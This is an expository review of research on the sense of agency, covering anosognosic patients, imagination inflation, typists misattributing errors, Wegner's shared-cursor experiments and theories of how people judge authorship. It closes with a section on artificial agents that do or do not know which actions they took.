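Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, in *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012), found a way to detect an intention to move one hand from the movements of the other. When a healthy person draws straight lines with the right hand and circles with the left, the lines bulge into ovals because the plan for one hand interferes with the plan for the other. The researchers asked blindfolded participants to draw vertical lines with the right hand for 12 seconds at a time. In some trials they also asked them to draw circles with the left hand, and in others only to imagine drawing them. A tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed from a straight line.

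Three patients with anosognosia took part, along with five paralysed patients who knew they were paralysed and ten healthy people. When the anosognosic patients tried to draw circles with their paralysed left hand, the lines they drew with their right hand became oval. Each of the three showed this effect, and it was about as large as in healthy people who drew with both hands. The three patients rated the left hand's drawing at 3, 4 and 4 on a scale where 4 meant "very good", although the hand had drawn nothing. The five aware patients drew straight lines throughout. Imagining circles had no reliable effect in any group, so the anosognosic patients must have done more than imagine the movement.

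Two other patients had motor neglect, in which people can move a limb but rarely use it. Their lines also stayed straight, so a patient may form no plan to move an arm even when it works. Patients with a paralysed arm may still form a normal plan.

Garbarini and Pia also describe a version of the test that measured timing. Healthy people reach more slowly for a near, large target with one hand if the other hand has to reach for a far, small one. In patients with anosognosia, the healthy hand slowed in the same way when the paralysed hand was given the far, small target.

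Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report a study that tested whether patients can still represent a movement of a paralysed arm. Eight patients with anosognosia, ten patients aware of their paralysis and 22 healthy people saw a picture of a two-coloured handle and said which end their thumb would touch if they grasped it. The two hands mirror each other, so the researchers could check the answers for the paralysed hand against real grasps with the good one. Both groups of patients were right about 80% of the time.

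These results count heavily against Heilman's account as a general explanation, but they don't yet show that the intention causes the false belief. The aware patients had known about their paralysis for weeks and may not have tried to draw the circles. So the belief that one can move the arm may lead to the attempt, rather than the other way round.

Another group of patients, who knew that their left arm was paralysed, complicates the drawing test further. When an examiner's left hand lay beside the paralysed arm, they took that hand for their own. While it drew circles, the lines they drew with their right hand became oval, and they claimed to have drawn the circles themselves. One explained, "I performed the movement with the power of my thought". Seeing a hand that patients take to be their own can apparently start the plan, so oval lines don't prove that the patient first decided to move.

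### Does the feedback reach them?

To separate Frith's account from Berti's, researchers have to find out whether patients can perceive that the limb is still. In the small study by Garbarini and colleagues, one of the three anosognosic patients, AB, had normal touch and position sense on the paralysed side in the clinical tests. Blindfolded, AB still rated the left hand's drawing at 3 out of 4. One of the aware patients had moderate losses of both senses. Sensory loss is therefore not necessary for the false belief and doesn't always produce it.

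*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested how patients with a paralysed left hand use visual evidence. Four patients had anosognosia and four did not. The researchers placed a realistic rubber hand where the left hand should be and led patients to believe it was theirs. In some trials they told the patient to move the hand. In others they said an experimenter would move it, or gave the patient no reason to expect movement. The rubber hand sometimes stayed still, and the researchers then asked, "Did your left hand move?"

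When the anosognosic patients had intended to move the hand themselves, they were more likely than the aware patients to say it had moved. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could tell that it had stayed still. The aware patients did not claim movement in either case. The hand was in the same place each time, so a general failure to see that side of space can't explain the errors. Nor can a general inability to notice that something has gone wrong.

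Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that in these patients the intention to move dominates the visual evidence. This favours Berti's account over any version of Frith's in which the feedback never arrives. A damaged comparator could explain the patients' answers, but so could a brain that gives its own prediction too much weight relative to visual feedback, as in the earlier example of the arm that stays where it is. With four patients in each group, the experiment can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

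In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) asked how patients' beliefs change after a failed attempt. All 26 patients had a paralysed left side, and 11 had anosognosia. Each patient looked at an object that takes two hands to use, such as a pair of gloves or a knife and fork, and predicted how well they would manage on a scale from 0 to 10. They then had up to a minute to try, rated how well they had done, and made a new prediction. The objects lay 30 cm to the patient's right in one half of the experiment and 30 cm to the left in the other.

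Before trying, the anosognosic patients were far too optimistic. After trying, most recognized that they had failed, whether the gloves or cutlery had been on the left or the right. But when the objects had been on the left, most patients raised their prediction again immediately after admitting the failure. When the objects had been on the right, their new predictions stayed close to what they had just observed.

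The researchers modelled the new prediction with the same kind of rule that describes the estimate of a hand's position:

new prediction = old prediction + weight × (rating of the attempt − old prediction)

One version based the weight on patients' confidence in their ratings. The other set it to 1 / (1 + ν), where ν measures neglect, a tendency to overlook one side of space that is common after right-hemisphere strokes. Suppose a patient predicts 8 and then rates the attempt at 2. The new prediction is 2 if ν is 0, and 5 if ν is 1. For objects on the left, the neglect version came closer than the confidence version to patients' actual predictions. The difference between the two sides was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the analysis included about ten patients.

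The two studies asked about different parts of an action, which may explain why these patients seem to contradict the ones in the rubber-hand experiment, who said that a motionless hand had moved. "Did your left hand move?" concerns execution, while "How well have you done it?" concerns the effect. Someone who has failed to put on a pair of gloves can see the gloves lying on the table even if the comparator for the arm is damaged, because seeing them there takes no motor prediction. If this explanation is right, Kirsch and colleagues' results are compatible with Berti's account, but damage to the comparator can't fully explain the condition. Something must also keep the evidence of each failure from changing what the patient expects next time.

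Evidence from outside the moment of acting can sometimes correct a patient's belief that they can move when repeated failure does not. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a woman with severe anosognosia who became immediately and permanently aware of her paralysis after watching a video of herself failing to reach with her left arm. They suggest that the video helped because she saw herself as another person would, at a time when she was not trying to move. Without a current intention, she would have had no prediction to override what she saw. In another study, patients who overestimated their own ability to walk gave more accurate answers when the examiner asked how well he would walk in their condition.

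The woman later said that while she was unaware of the paralysis, she had kept hoping she could move, which hints at an emotional element. Some patients also hate the paralysed limb or insist that it belongs to someone else, which a comparator for arm movements does not explain. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) review the field in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* and conclude that clinicians need to assess non-motor aspects as well. Berti's account fits the false belief of movement best of the three, but it probably describes one component of a mixed condition.

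### Remembering an action one only imagined

Kirsch and colleagues note that people with anosognosia also tend to confuse actions they imagined with actions they carried out. Healthy people do this too if enough time has passed.

Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues first found the effect with childhood events. According to the University of Washington's *Experiments show that simply imagining fictitious childhood events sometimes makes people believe* (1997), people rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them, spent about a minute imagining some of them, and later rated them again. Of those who imagined having broken a window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not imagine it. But nobody could check what had happened in their childhoods, and the exercise may have revived some true memories.

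In *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), Goff and Roediger controlled the original events, so they knew which actions each participant had performed. In the first session, participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined others and only heard the instructions for the rest. In a second session, they imagined various actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. In a third, they reported what they had done in the first session. The more often they had imagined an action, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it, even if it had not been part of the first session.

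In *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults* (2006), Thomas and Bulevich used the same design with 54 younger and 54 older adults. They chose bizarre actions, such as kissing a toy frog, that participants were unlikely to perform at home between sessions. The table shows how often participants said they had performed an action in the first session when it had not come up in that session in any form.

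| Times imagined in the second session | Younger adults, after 2 days | Younger adults, after 2 weeks | Older adults, after 2 days | Older adults, after 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

Imagining an action also helped people remember performing it when they really had. After two weeks, older adults correctly recalled performing 48% of these actions if they had not imagined them since, and 89% if they had imagined them five times. Repeated imagining thus made people more willing to say they had performed an action, whether or not they had.

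The usual explanation is that memories don't record their source. People infer it from the details, and a memory of acting normally contains more of what they saw and felt. Repeatedly imagining an action adds such details to a memory that had none, and memories of real actions lose them over the following weeks. Thomas and Bulevich tested this in a second experiment by advising some participants to try to recall how an object had felt in their hand, or what colour it was, before they answered. Among older adults, the advice reduced false claims about actions they had imagined five times from 46% to 31% when they were tested after two weeks, and from 20% to 6% after two days. The older adults must therefore have stored some useful evidence that they didn't consult unprompted. The advice made almost no difference to younger adults, perhaps because they already used such details.

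The effect also occurs outside the laboratory and without many repetitions. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and either performed or imagined actions like the one in the title. Two weeks later, some of them remembered performing actions they had imagined just once.

Unlike the stroke patients, a participant who imagines kissing a frog knows while doing so that it is only imagination. The mistake arises later, so a correct belief at the time doesn't guarantee a correct report afterwards.

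### Knowing what one is doing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation, much as they know the position of their limbs. A man normally knows that his knee is bent, but "nothing shews him the position of his limbs". He doesn't work it out from a tingle, for example. Likewise, the woman posting her letter doesn't have to watch her arm to know that she is posting it.

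Bermúdez (2018), in *First Person Awareness of Agency*, disagrees. He argues that people have reasons for judging that they are acting, and that these reasons come from experience, such as awareness of a bodily movement and its goal. On his view, this experience shows people from the inside that they are acting, without their having to watch themselves as another person would.

The standard counterexample to Anscombe is Davidson's man pressing on his pen to make carbon copies, who acts intentionally without the knowledge her view seems to require. The paralysed patients are the reverse case, since they seem to have the knowledge but do not act.

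CR's mistake alone does not refute Anscombe, because Anscombe made a claim about knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Similarly, people can learn things by seeing even though they sometimes see things that aren't there. Anscombe also explained ordinary mistakes about one's own actions. If a man shops from a list and comes home with the wrong things, she wrote, the mistake lies in what he did and not in the list. She could likewise say that nothing is wrong with CR's intention and that her arm has failed to carry it out.

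The patients whose limbs moved under premotor stimulation are not a problem for her view either. They did not intend the movement, so she would not expect them to know about it without observation. Strangely, they also failed to notice it by observation.

The more serious difficulty is that CR's belief seems to have the same basis as a healthy person's. Both intend to move an arm and conclude that they are moving it. If both rely only on the intention, it is unclear why the healthy person has knowledge rather than a belief that happens to be true. One reply is that a healthy person's intentions reliably lead to movement, and this reliability turns the belief into knowledge. Another is that feedback matters even when nobody pays attention to it, because a healthy person would have noticed if the arm had stayed still. The patients who said "STOP" when an electrode halted their hand did notice.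 If this second reply is right, the belief starts from the intention but counts as knowledge only while a working check could correct it. Anscombe would then be right about how people normally arrive at the belief, but not about everything that makes it knowledge.

A defender could instead fall back on a smaller claim. In Bermúdez's example, someone types a group email to set up a meeting while the internet connection is down. They aren't setting up the meeting, so they can't be aware of doing so, but they can still be aware of pressing the keys. The carbon copier can likewise fall back from "I am making ten copies" to "I am pressing hard". But CR's arm doesn't move, so she can't truthfully say "I am moving my arm", let alone "I have moved it". She can truthfully say only "I am trying to move it", and the oval lines suggest that patients like her are trying to move.

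Amputees with phantom limbs show that this distinction occurs in practice. Some vividly feel that they are moving the missing hand, and intending to move it interferes with what the other hand is drawing, just as it does in the anosognosic patients. They have the same intention as those patients and a similar feeling, but they know that no hand has moved, because their undamaged brains let them take the rest of the evidence into account.

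The cases therefore separate knowing what one is trying to do from knowing that it was done, and only the second clearly needs evidence from outside the intention. Anscombe made a stronger claim, that people know without observation what they are actually doing and not merely what they have in mind. Even the weaker claim, that they know without observation what they are trying to do, may not be completely safe. When the parietal current made a man believe that he had talked, his muscles showed no activity and he had no reason of his own to speak. Neither his own account nor the muscle recordings can settle whether he had tried to talk or only had the impression of having tried.

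## How people come to judge "I did that"

A comparator outputs the difference between predicted and actual feedback, but not the reason for it. If a cursor drifts left while someone tries to push the mouse straight ahead, their hand may have slipped, or another person may be steering. The mismatch can be the same in both cases, so people have to draw on other things they know to judge whether they made a mistake or someone else acted. Psychologists study this judgment mainly by giving people misleading evidence about their own actions.

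### Taking someone else's hand for one's own

In 1963 the psychologist Torsten Nielsen had people draw a straight line while they watched what they took to be their own hand. According to *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* (Rothacher, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), in some trials a mirror showed participants an experimenter's hand instead of their own. The experimenter's hand followed the same line but drifted slightly to one side, and participants steered to the opposite side to correct an error that wasn't theirs. *Avatar error in your favor* (Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) reports that they made these corrections involuntarily and still regarded the hand as their own.

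Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants, who drew with a hidden hand, likewise corrected for small deviations they could not report. People can miss larger distortions too. Carruthers cites a study in which people judged feedback distorted by 25 degrees to be an accurate picture of their movement in 21.9% of trials.

Someone who notices a distortion may still regard the movement as their own. In *Effect of Distorted Visual Feedback on the Sense of Agency*, Farrer, Bouchereau and colleagues (2008) separated these two judgements by asking participants, who moved a hand while watching a screen, whether they had seen their own movement, a distorted version of it, or the experimenter's movement. The screen always showed the participant's own movement, sometimes shifted in space or time. Participants credited the experimenter only when the spatial distortion was large, and timing mattered less.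 People may tolerate delays because they often encounter them, for example on a slow computer, whereas a hand that moves in the wrong direction usually belongs to someone else.

People also sometimes mistake someone else's movements for their own when the two look alike. In a 1997 study by Daprati and colleagues, participants moved a hidden hand while a screen showed either that hand or an experimenter's. Participants rarely made mistakes when the experimenter performed a different movement. When the experimenter performed the same movement, with only slight differences in timing and form, they took the experimenter's hand for their own in about 30% of trials.

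Patients with delusions of control feel that someone else is moving their body, yet in this test they claimed the experimenter's hand as their own more often than healthy people did. Carruthers attributes both the delusion and the mistaken claims to a loss of access to predicted feedback. On his account, the comparator can't find the match that normally produces a feeling of agency if it has no prediction. The patients also have a poorer idea of which movement they made, so they can mistake a similar movement by the experimenter for their own.

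Some patients with damage to the parietal cortex performed the required gestures clumsily, saw the experimenter's hand perform them well, and mistook that hand for their own. Some of them remarked that they had done better than before. These patients showed no other sign of a disturbed sense of agency.

The neurologist Matthis Synofzik objects that Daprati's question, "Was it your hand?", is about who owns the hand, not who caused the movement. Carruthers accepts the distinction but replies that people need a sense of agency to recognize themselves in this kind of test. The answer also depends on other things, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the feeling of agency has failed.

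### What typists report and how their fingers react

Typing lets researchers compare people's judgments of their own actions with a separate sign of what their motor system has registered. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists to type single words while a program secretly altered the text on the screen, inserting errors on 6% of trials and correcting about 45% of the typists' real errors. The researchers asked the typists whether they had typed each word correctly and measured their typing speed.

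| Keys pressed | Word on the screen | Typical report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | "Correct" | Normal |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Error" | Slower |
| Wrong | Corrected by the program | "Correct" | Slower |
| Correct | Error inserted by the program | "Error" | Normal |

The typists took credit for the program's corrections and blamed themselves for its errors. But their fingers slowed only after errors they had made themselves, whether or not those errors appeared on the screen. Some part of the motor system had therefore distinguished real errors from inserted ones, even though the typists did not do so in their reports.

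Logan and Crump explain the difference with two control loops. The outer loop chooses the words and checks the screen for errors. The inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and monitors the fingers, mainly through touch and the sense of movement. When the inner loop detects a wrong keystroke, it slows the hands, but it doesn't send the outer loop a clear signal that the typist could use in a report. Kalfaoglu and Stafford (2014), in *Performance breakdown effects dissociate from error detection effects in typing*, compare the outer loop to the control systems that keep behaviour in line with long-term goals.

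Typists also have little explicit knowledge of the keyboard. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) asked skilled typists in which direction one letter lies from another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard answered more slowly and less accurately than those who could look at it or type the two letters first. This supports the idea that the outer loop has little direct access to the information the inner loop uses to type.

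The typists had good reason to rely on the screen. An ordinary computer displays whatever they type, so judging by the screen alone would produce no mistakes. The experiment broke this link between keys and screen. Suppose a typist mistypes 80 words out of 1,000, and the program corrects 36 of these and inserts errors into 60 other words. The screen then shows 104 wrong words, only 44 of which the typist caused. A typist who judges by the screen alone will misjudge 96 words, the 36 that the program corrected and the 60 into which it inserted errors.

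In another experiment, Logan and Crump told typists that the program might insert or correct errors, and let them attribute a result to the program. The typists now recognized many of the inserted errors but still often took credit for corrected words, probably because they had reason to investigate an error but no reason to doubt that they had typed a word that looked right.

Delahaye and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in virtual reality. Players saw a virtual body that copied their movements, and they had to lift whichever finger a moving button passed over. The game sped up until they made mistakes. Sometimes the virtual hand lifted a different finger from the one the player had lifted, which either corrected a mistake or spoiled a correct response. The players knew this could happen, had practised spotting it and could press a pedal to report it. Even so, they noticed only about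 24% of the swaps in 3,256 trials, and were less likely to notice swaps that helped them.

A warning makes people more suspicious. Delahaye and colleagues cite earlier work by Burns in which a virtual arm could gradually rotate up to 45 degrees away from the real one without people noticing. When the experimenters warned people about the distortion, the limit fell to around 18 degrees. The warning gave people another explanation for a slight oddity they might otherwise have ignored, although it contained no new information about the arm's position.

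### A cursor that someone else stopped

People in the typing study had typed something themselves, but Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, asked whether people would claim an action that another person had carried out. In their theory, people experience will when they interpret a thought as the cause of an action, whether or not it was. They infer this much as they infer that one billiard ball set another in motion.

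To explain when people draw this inference, Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone who thinks that a branch of a tree is about to move, and then it does. After this has happened a few times, the person might begin to feel that they are moving the branch. Three conditions have to hold:

- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the movement. If the branch moves first, the thought is only an observation.
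- **Consistency:** the thought fits what happens. If the person thinks about the branch and a nearby chicken falls over, they won't feel responsible for the chicken.
- **Exclusivity:** no other cause is apparent. A lumberjack pulling on the branch would spoil the effect.

To test priority, they paired each of 51 undergraduates with a confederate, a member of the research team who posed as another participant. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. After about 30 seconds, the participant heard ten seconds of music and was supposed to help stop the cursor while the music played. Both then marked a point on a line between "I allowed the stop to happen" and "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

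Participants also heard words through their headphones, supposedly as a distraction. The confederate instead heard secret instructions, which on four trials said to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. On those trials, the participant heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

According to Carruthers, participants gave an average rating of about 56 when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before a forced stop. Their ratings were significantly lower when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. When the confederate let them stop the cursor freely, they showed no tendency to stop on the objects they had heard named, which suggests that hearing "swan" had not led them to try to steer there.

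Wegner's conclusion that, in the forced trials, "the person didn't actually do it", quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, is too strong. The participants' hands were on the board, they were moving the cursor jointly with someone else, and they had agreed to stop during the music. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that participants also gave an average rating of 56 when the confederate let them stop the cursor freely. So a rating of 56 after a forced stop shows that hearing the right word at the right time increased the share of a joint action that people claimed, not that they felt sole authorship.

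The scale also covers intention, which is not the same as authorship. The paper *Conscious intention* notes that the experiment appears to show people mistakenly believing that they intended something. If so, people can be wrong about what they meant to do as well as what they did. But someone who intended to stop somewhere and happened to be thinking of a swan may not have had a clear answer to give about their intention.

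### Does the effect hold up?

Later support comes largely from conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different task. In the 2004 "helping hands" experiment by Wegner and others, a participant stood with their arms at their sides while a hidden helper reached forward, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participant's should be. Participants who heard each instruction before the helper carried it out felt more control over the arms than those who heard nothing or heard a different instruction. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many later studies that found comparable effects with other actions and outcomes. But the samples are often small. *Ageing and agency*, which tested younger and older adults with helping hands, had 14 people in each group and cites earlier studies with 16 and 8.

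Another version used eight tiles on a computer screen. The participant controlled one square and the computer controlled another, and the two squares moved around the tiles in opposite directions. When a cue appeared, the participant pressed a key and a tile turned black, supposedly to show where one of the squares had stopped. In the relevant trials, the researchers had fixed the black tile's position in advance. If that tile flashed for 34 milliseconds just before the cue, participants felt more responsible for the result. The flash also slowed their reactions, so their square was less likely to have stopped there. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008, they found the effect only in women. Carruthers considers this a reason to doubt what the task measures.

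People can also take credit for mental work they did not do. In Preston and Wegner's *The Eureka Error*, 26 women took turns with a partner solving anagrams. Each anagram appeared four seconds before its solution, and a red dot signalled when participants should squeeze a handgrip. In a later memory test, they wrongly claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams if they had squeezed during the puzzle and relaxed when the solution appeared. With the other patterns of squeezing, the figure was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Solving a problem normally takes effort that eases once the answer arrives, so participants apparently mistook the effort of squeezing for the effort of thinking. In further experiments, a hard-to-read font had the same effect, and participants made fewer false claims if they paid attention to where the effort came from.

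When another cause seems plausible, people can make the opposite error and attribute their own actions to it. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which a confederate's fingers rested on the participant's while the participant heard easy yes-or-no questions. Participants were asked to sense the confederate's tiny muscle movements and press the answer for them. They answered correctly 87% of the time, and attributed 37% of the influence on these answers to the confederate, who had not heard the questions.

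These errors show that people partly infer authorship from cues that can mislead them, but not that conscious thoughts never cause actions. Wegner later wrote that conscious will indicates that "we think we have caused an action" and doesn't reveal what caused it. That is compatible with people being right most of the time. The typists who relied on the screen, for example, used a method that fails only when someone tampers with it.

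### Can a comparator deliver the verdict alone?

According to a simple theory, people feel that they acted only if feedback matches the comparator's prediction. Sato and Yasuda tested this in 2005 by teaching people which tone each of two buttons produced. When a press produced the expected tone, participants rated their authorship of it at 100 out of 100. They gave lower ratings if the tone was different or late. In a second experiment, the computer sometimes played the tone itself, when the participant's press would normally have produced it. Participants who pressed at their usual speed tended to say they had produced it.

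Both results fit the comparator theory, but the third doesn't settle whether the theory is right. Participants had to respond to a letter surrounded by distracting letters and often pressed the wrong button. They recognized these presses as errors, but their sense of authorship was no weaker. Sato and Yasuda concluded that awareness of one's intention plays no role in producing the sense of agency. Carruthers replies that the motor system must have planned the wrong press, or it would not have happened. Feedback from the press would then have matched the motor plan, even though the press conflicted with the instruction the person was trying to follow.

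The typing study is harder to explain with a comparator. The inner loop behaves much like one, and it distinguished real errors from inserted ones. If the typists' verdicts had come from this loop, they would have rejected the inserted errors and admitted the corrected ones. A defender could add a second comparator that checks the intended word against the screen. This would explain why typists took credit for corrected words, which matched what they intended. But an inserted error is a mismatch, and typists concluded "I made a mistake", not "someone else did this". A mismatch can even be evidence of authorship if the person knows that they often make that kind of error.

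The helping-hands experiment poses a different problem because the participants kept their arms still, so they had no motor command from which to predict the helper's movements. Some might have moved slightly without noticing. Wegner and colleagues tested this by asking people either to copy the movements with their arms at their sides or to tap their legs. Copying increased the sense of control, but tapping did not reduce it, even though the movements people felt did not match those they saw.

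Carruthers suggests that the comparator can mistake one kind of signal for another. Jones and colleagues had proposed that a heard word or a flashed tile acts as a substitute for a prediction. If the comparator treats "swan" as a prediction, a stop on the swan will produce a match. This could save the theory, but the theory would lose much of its appeal. The original comparator used a copy of the motor command because only the agent's own actions produce one, and a comparator that accepts any recent thought loses that advantage.

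### Experience and self-narrative

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie (2007) argue that comparators produce the experience of acting, while judgements about one's actions can also draw on a self-narrative, a person's ongoing account of who they are, what they are doing and why. People usually accept their experience without further thought. They turn to the narrative when the experience is unclear or when someone asks them to explain themselves.

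On this view, a typist can judge "I mistyped that" because it fits a plausible story. She was typing, nobody else was using the keyboard, and she sometimes hits the wrong key. The process that slowed her fingers never became part of that story. The theory also explains why warnings help, since they introduce another possible cause, a program that alters words.

The shared-cursor result fits this account if the ratings are judgements rather than descriptions of a feeling. Carruthers doubts that this can explain the helping-hands study, because the researchers asked how much control participants *felt*. But someone with only a vague feeling may answer by working out what they must have felt. The flashed tile is a more serious difficulty. It appeared for only 34 milliseconds, which the researchers intended to be too brief for participants to see consciously. People can't easily base a judgement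 on something they didn't know they saw, unless it made the final position seem familiar or expected.

A patient with an anarchic hand provides the clearest evidence that a theory needs both feeling and judgement. Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, reports that he knew he was making the movements but added, "It just doesn't feel like me." He judged that the action was his without feeling that it was. The slowing of the typists' fingers is weaker evidence for the distinction, because a motor system can detect an error without the person feeling anything.

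### Awareness that comes from intending

Mylopoulos uses the anarchic hand to argue against the comparator theory. The hand reaches for objects and grasps them accurately, so its movements can't differ much from what the motor system predicted. According to the theory, the patient should therefore feel that he is acting, but he doesn't. Mylopoulos concludes that awareness of acting doesn't come from a mechanism for controlling movements, and proposes that it comes from the intention to act. On her account, when a person forms an intention to move now, they automatically form the thought that they are acting. Feedback isn't needed to produce this thought, but it can disrupt it by revealing that something has gone wrong.

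Like the motor-signal model, her view does not require a match with feedback, but it starts from a conscious-level intention rather than a motor command. Mylopoulos also answers Carruthers's point about G.L., the patient without touch or body position sense who had not felt in control of her gestures. Mylopoulos notes that people often gesture out of habit with little conscious intention, so G.L. may have been unaware that she was moving at all. I.W., the other patient with this loss, once retold a cartoon with his hands hidden from him. After 20 seconds and 14 gestures, he announced that he was starting to use his hands. Carruthers thinks that I.W. knew this only from his intention to begin. Mylopoulos replies that she thinks awareness of acting arises in exactly this way.

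She also relies on the finding that people report having moved slightly earlier than they did, before any feedback could have arrived. But Carruthers pointed out that people give these reports after they move. In one study, magnetic pulses delivered 200 milliseconds after people began to move shifted the reported time about 9 milliseconds later, so events after an action can affect when people think it happened. Mylopoulos points out that the reported time was still 41 milliseconds before the movement. The pulses might also have degraded signals from preparing the movement and made people rely more than usual on later feedback.

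Her theory explains why typists took credit for corrected words. They had meant to type the word, and nothing on the screen contradicted that. The theory is less clear about inserted errors. The screen then showed a result typists had not intended, which on her account could have disrupted their awareness of acting. Instead, they still believed they had typed the word and concluded that they had typed it badly. She could reply that her theory concerns awareness of moving one's fingers, which a wrong letter on the screen doesn't call into question. But then the theory doesn't explain the judgement about the word. It also doesn't explain why hearing a word 5 seconds before a forced stop raised ratings more than hearing it 30 seconds before, since participants intended to stop in both cases.

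### Weighing the cues

Synofzik and his collaborators propose that people judge agency in two steps. First, the brain combines several cues into a feeling of agency, giving each a weight that depends on the situation. These cues include the comparator's output, the intention, the predicted feedback and what the person sees. Then the person uses beliefs and knowledge of the context to turn the feeling into a judgement about who acted. A patient with parietal damage might give no weight to missing feedback from the arm and rely on vision instead. A typist gives the screen a high weight when she judges a word, even though her inner loop relies on her fingers.

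This account fits all the results, including the effect of warnings, which change what people believe in the second step. Carruthers objects that it may fit any result. A defender can set a cue's weight to zero if it seems to have no influence, and can propose another cue if people feel agency without any known cue. Carruthers admits that the weighting account handles the awkward cases more naturally than his own adjustments to the comparator do. He still prefers the comparator because he can state what would refute it, such as a sense of agency in someone who has no predicted or actual feedback to compare.

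The objection is easy to see in a simplified version with two cues. Let *f* be 1 if the fingers pressed the right keys and 0 if they did not, and let *s* be 1 if the screen shows the right word and 0 if it does not. A typist's confidence that she typed the word correctly is then

confidence = w × s + (1 − w) × f

where w is the weight on the screen. For an inserted error, *f* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the confidence is 1 − w. If the typist reports 0.2, w must be 0.8. If she reports 0.7, w must be 0.3. Any answer from 0 to 1 fits some weight, so a single result can't count against the theory.

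The theory is testable if the weight is fixed across cases. With w at 0.8, the typist's confidence in a corrected word should also be 0.8. If she reports 0.4, a fixed weight can't explain both answers. Synofzik's weights may change with the situation, however, so the theory needs a rule for how they change. One possible rule weights each cue by its precision, as in the estimate of a hand's position. Researchers could then measure each cue's precision before the experiment and use it to predict the verdict. Synofzik and his collaborators concede that if one model has to cover all the cases, the weighting process must do all the explaining. Until someone specifies the rule, their account describes well what a theory must explain but makes few predictions.

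Existing measurements don't yet suggest an obvious rule for how feedback about a movement and feedback about its outcome each affect people's sense of agency. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare the two. In some, reaching the goal raised people's sense of agency even when the movement on the screen lagged behind their own. In others, people moved a cursor toward falling targets, and interference with the cursor affected their ratings more than false hits did. Because such ratings are open to bias, Charalampaki and colleagues used a different measure. Forty people made pairs of throws in a partly virtual ball game. On one throw in each pair, the computer altered either the displayed arm movement or the flight of the ball. Participants chose the throw over which they had felt more control,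 then rated their confidence in that choice.

On average, people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for movements and outcomes. But people who judged their own accuracy well for one did not reliably do so for the other, and the movement and outcome conditions also produced different brain activity. Both findings come from exploratory analyses. If they hold up, "Did I move like that?" and "Did I make that happen?" may draw on partly separate processes, in which case one set of weights won't be enough for both.

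Rothacher and colleagues come closer to measuring a weight independently. They had 60 people walk toward a target in virtual reality while the scene slowly rotated, which made them walk in a curve without realizing it. In a separate test, participants tried to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame, which measures how much someone relies on vision over their sense of balance. The people most misled by the frame also needed the strongest rotation to notice that their path was curved. The walking test measured whether people noticed a distortion, not whom they credited with the movement. But a weighting theorist could give typists the rod-and-frame test first and use the results to predict which of them will accept the most blame for errors they did not make.

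## Artificial agents that are told their actions and agents that must infer them

The typists who relied on the screen could be wrong about what they had typed. Most formal models of artificial agents rule out this kind of mistake. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The environment always carries out the action the agent picked, and the learning algorithm records that action.

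AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment a computer program could simulate, rests on the same assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game's world. Such an agent can be wrong about what an action will lead to, but not about which action it took. This assumption doesn't hold for robots with worn motors, agents whose supervisors can overrule them, or language models that act by predicting text.

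### Agents that don't know what they did

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. An active inference agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to work out which states explain its observations, and to choose actions that should lead to the states it prefers. Torresan, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of such an agent in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*.

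The action-aware agent keeps a record of every action it has executed, which plays the role of an efference copy. It uses this record to work out where it is, so it only has to compare plans for the remaining steps. The action-unaware agent has observations but no record of its actions, so it considers whole sequences of actions, from the first step of an episode to the last, and scores each one by how well it explains what the agent has observed so far. To choose its next action, it combines this score with an estimate of how well the rest of the sequence would serve its goals.

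With four possible moves and three steps, for example, there are 64 sequences. If the agent finds itself one tile further left after the first step, only the 16 sequences that begin with "left" still fit what it sees. In a corner, two moves might both leave it where it was, and then it can't tell which it made.

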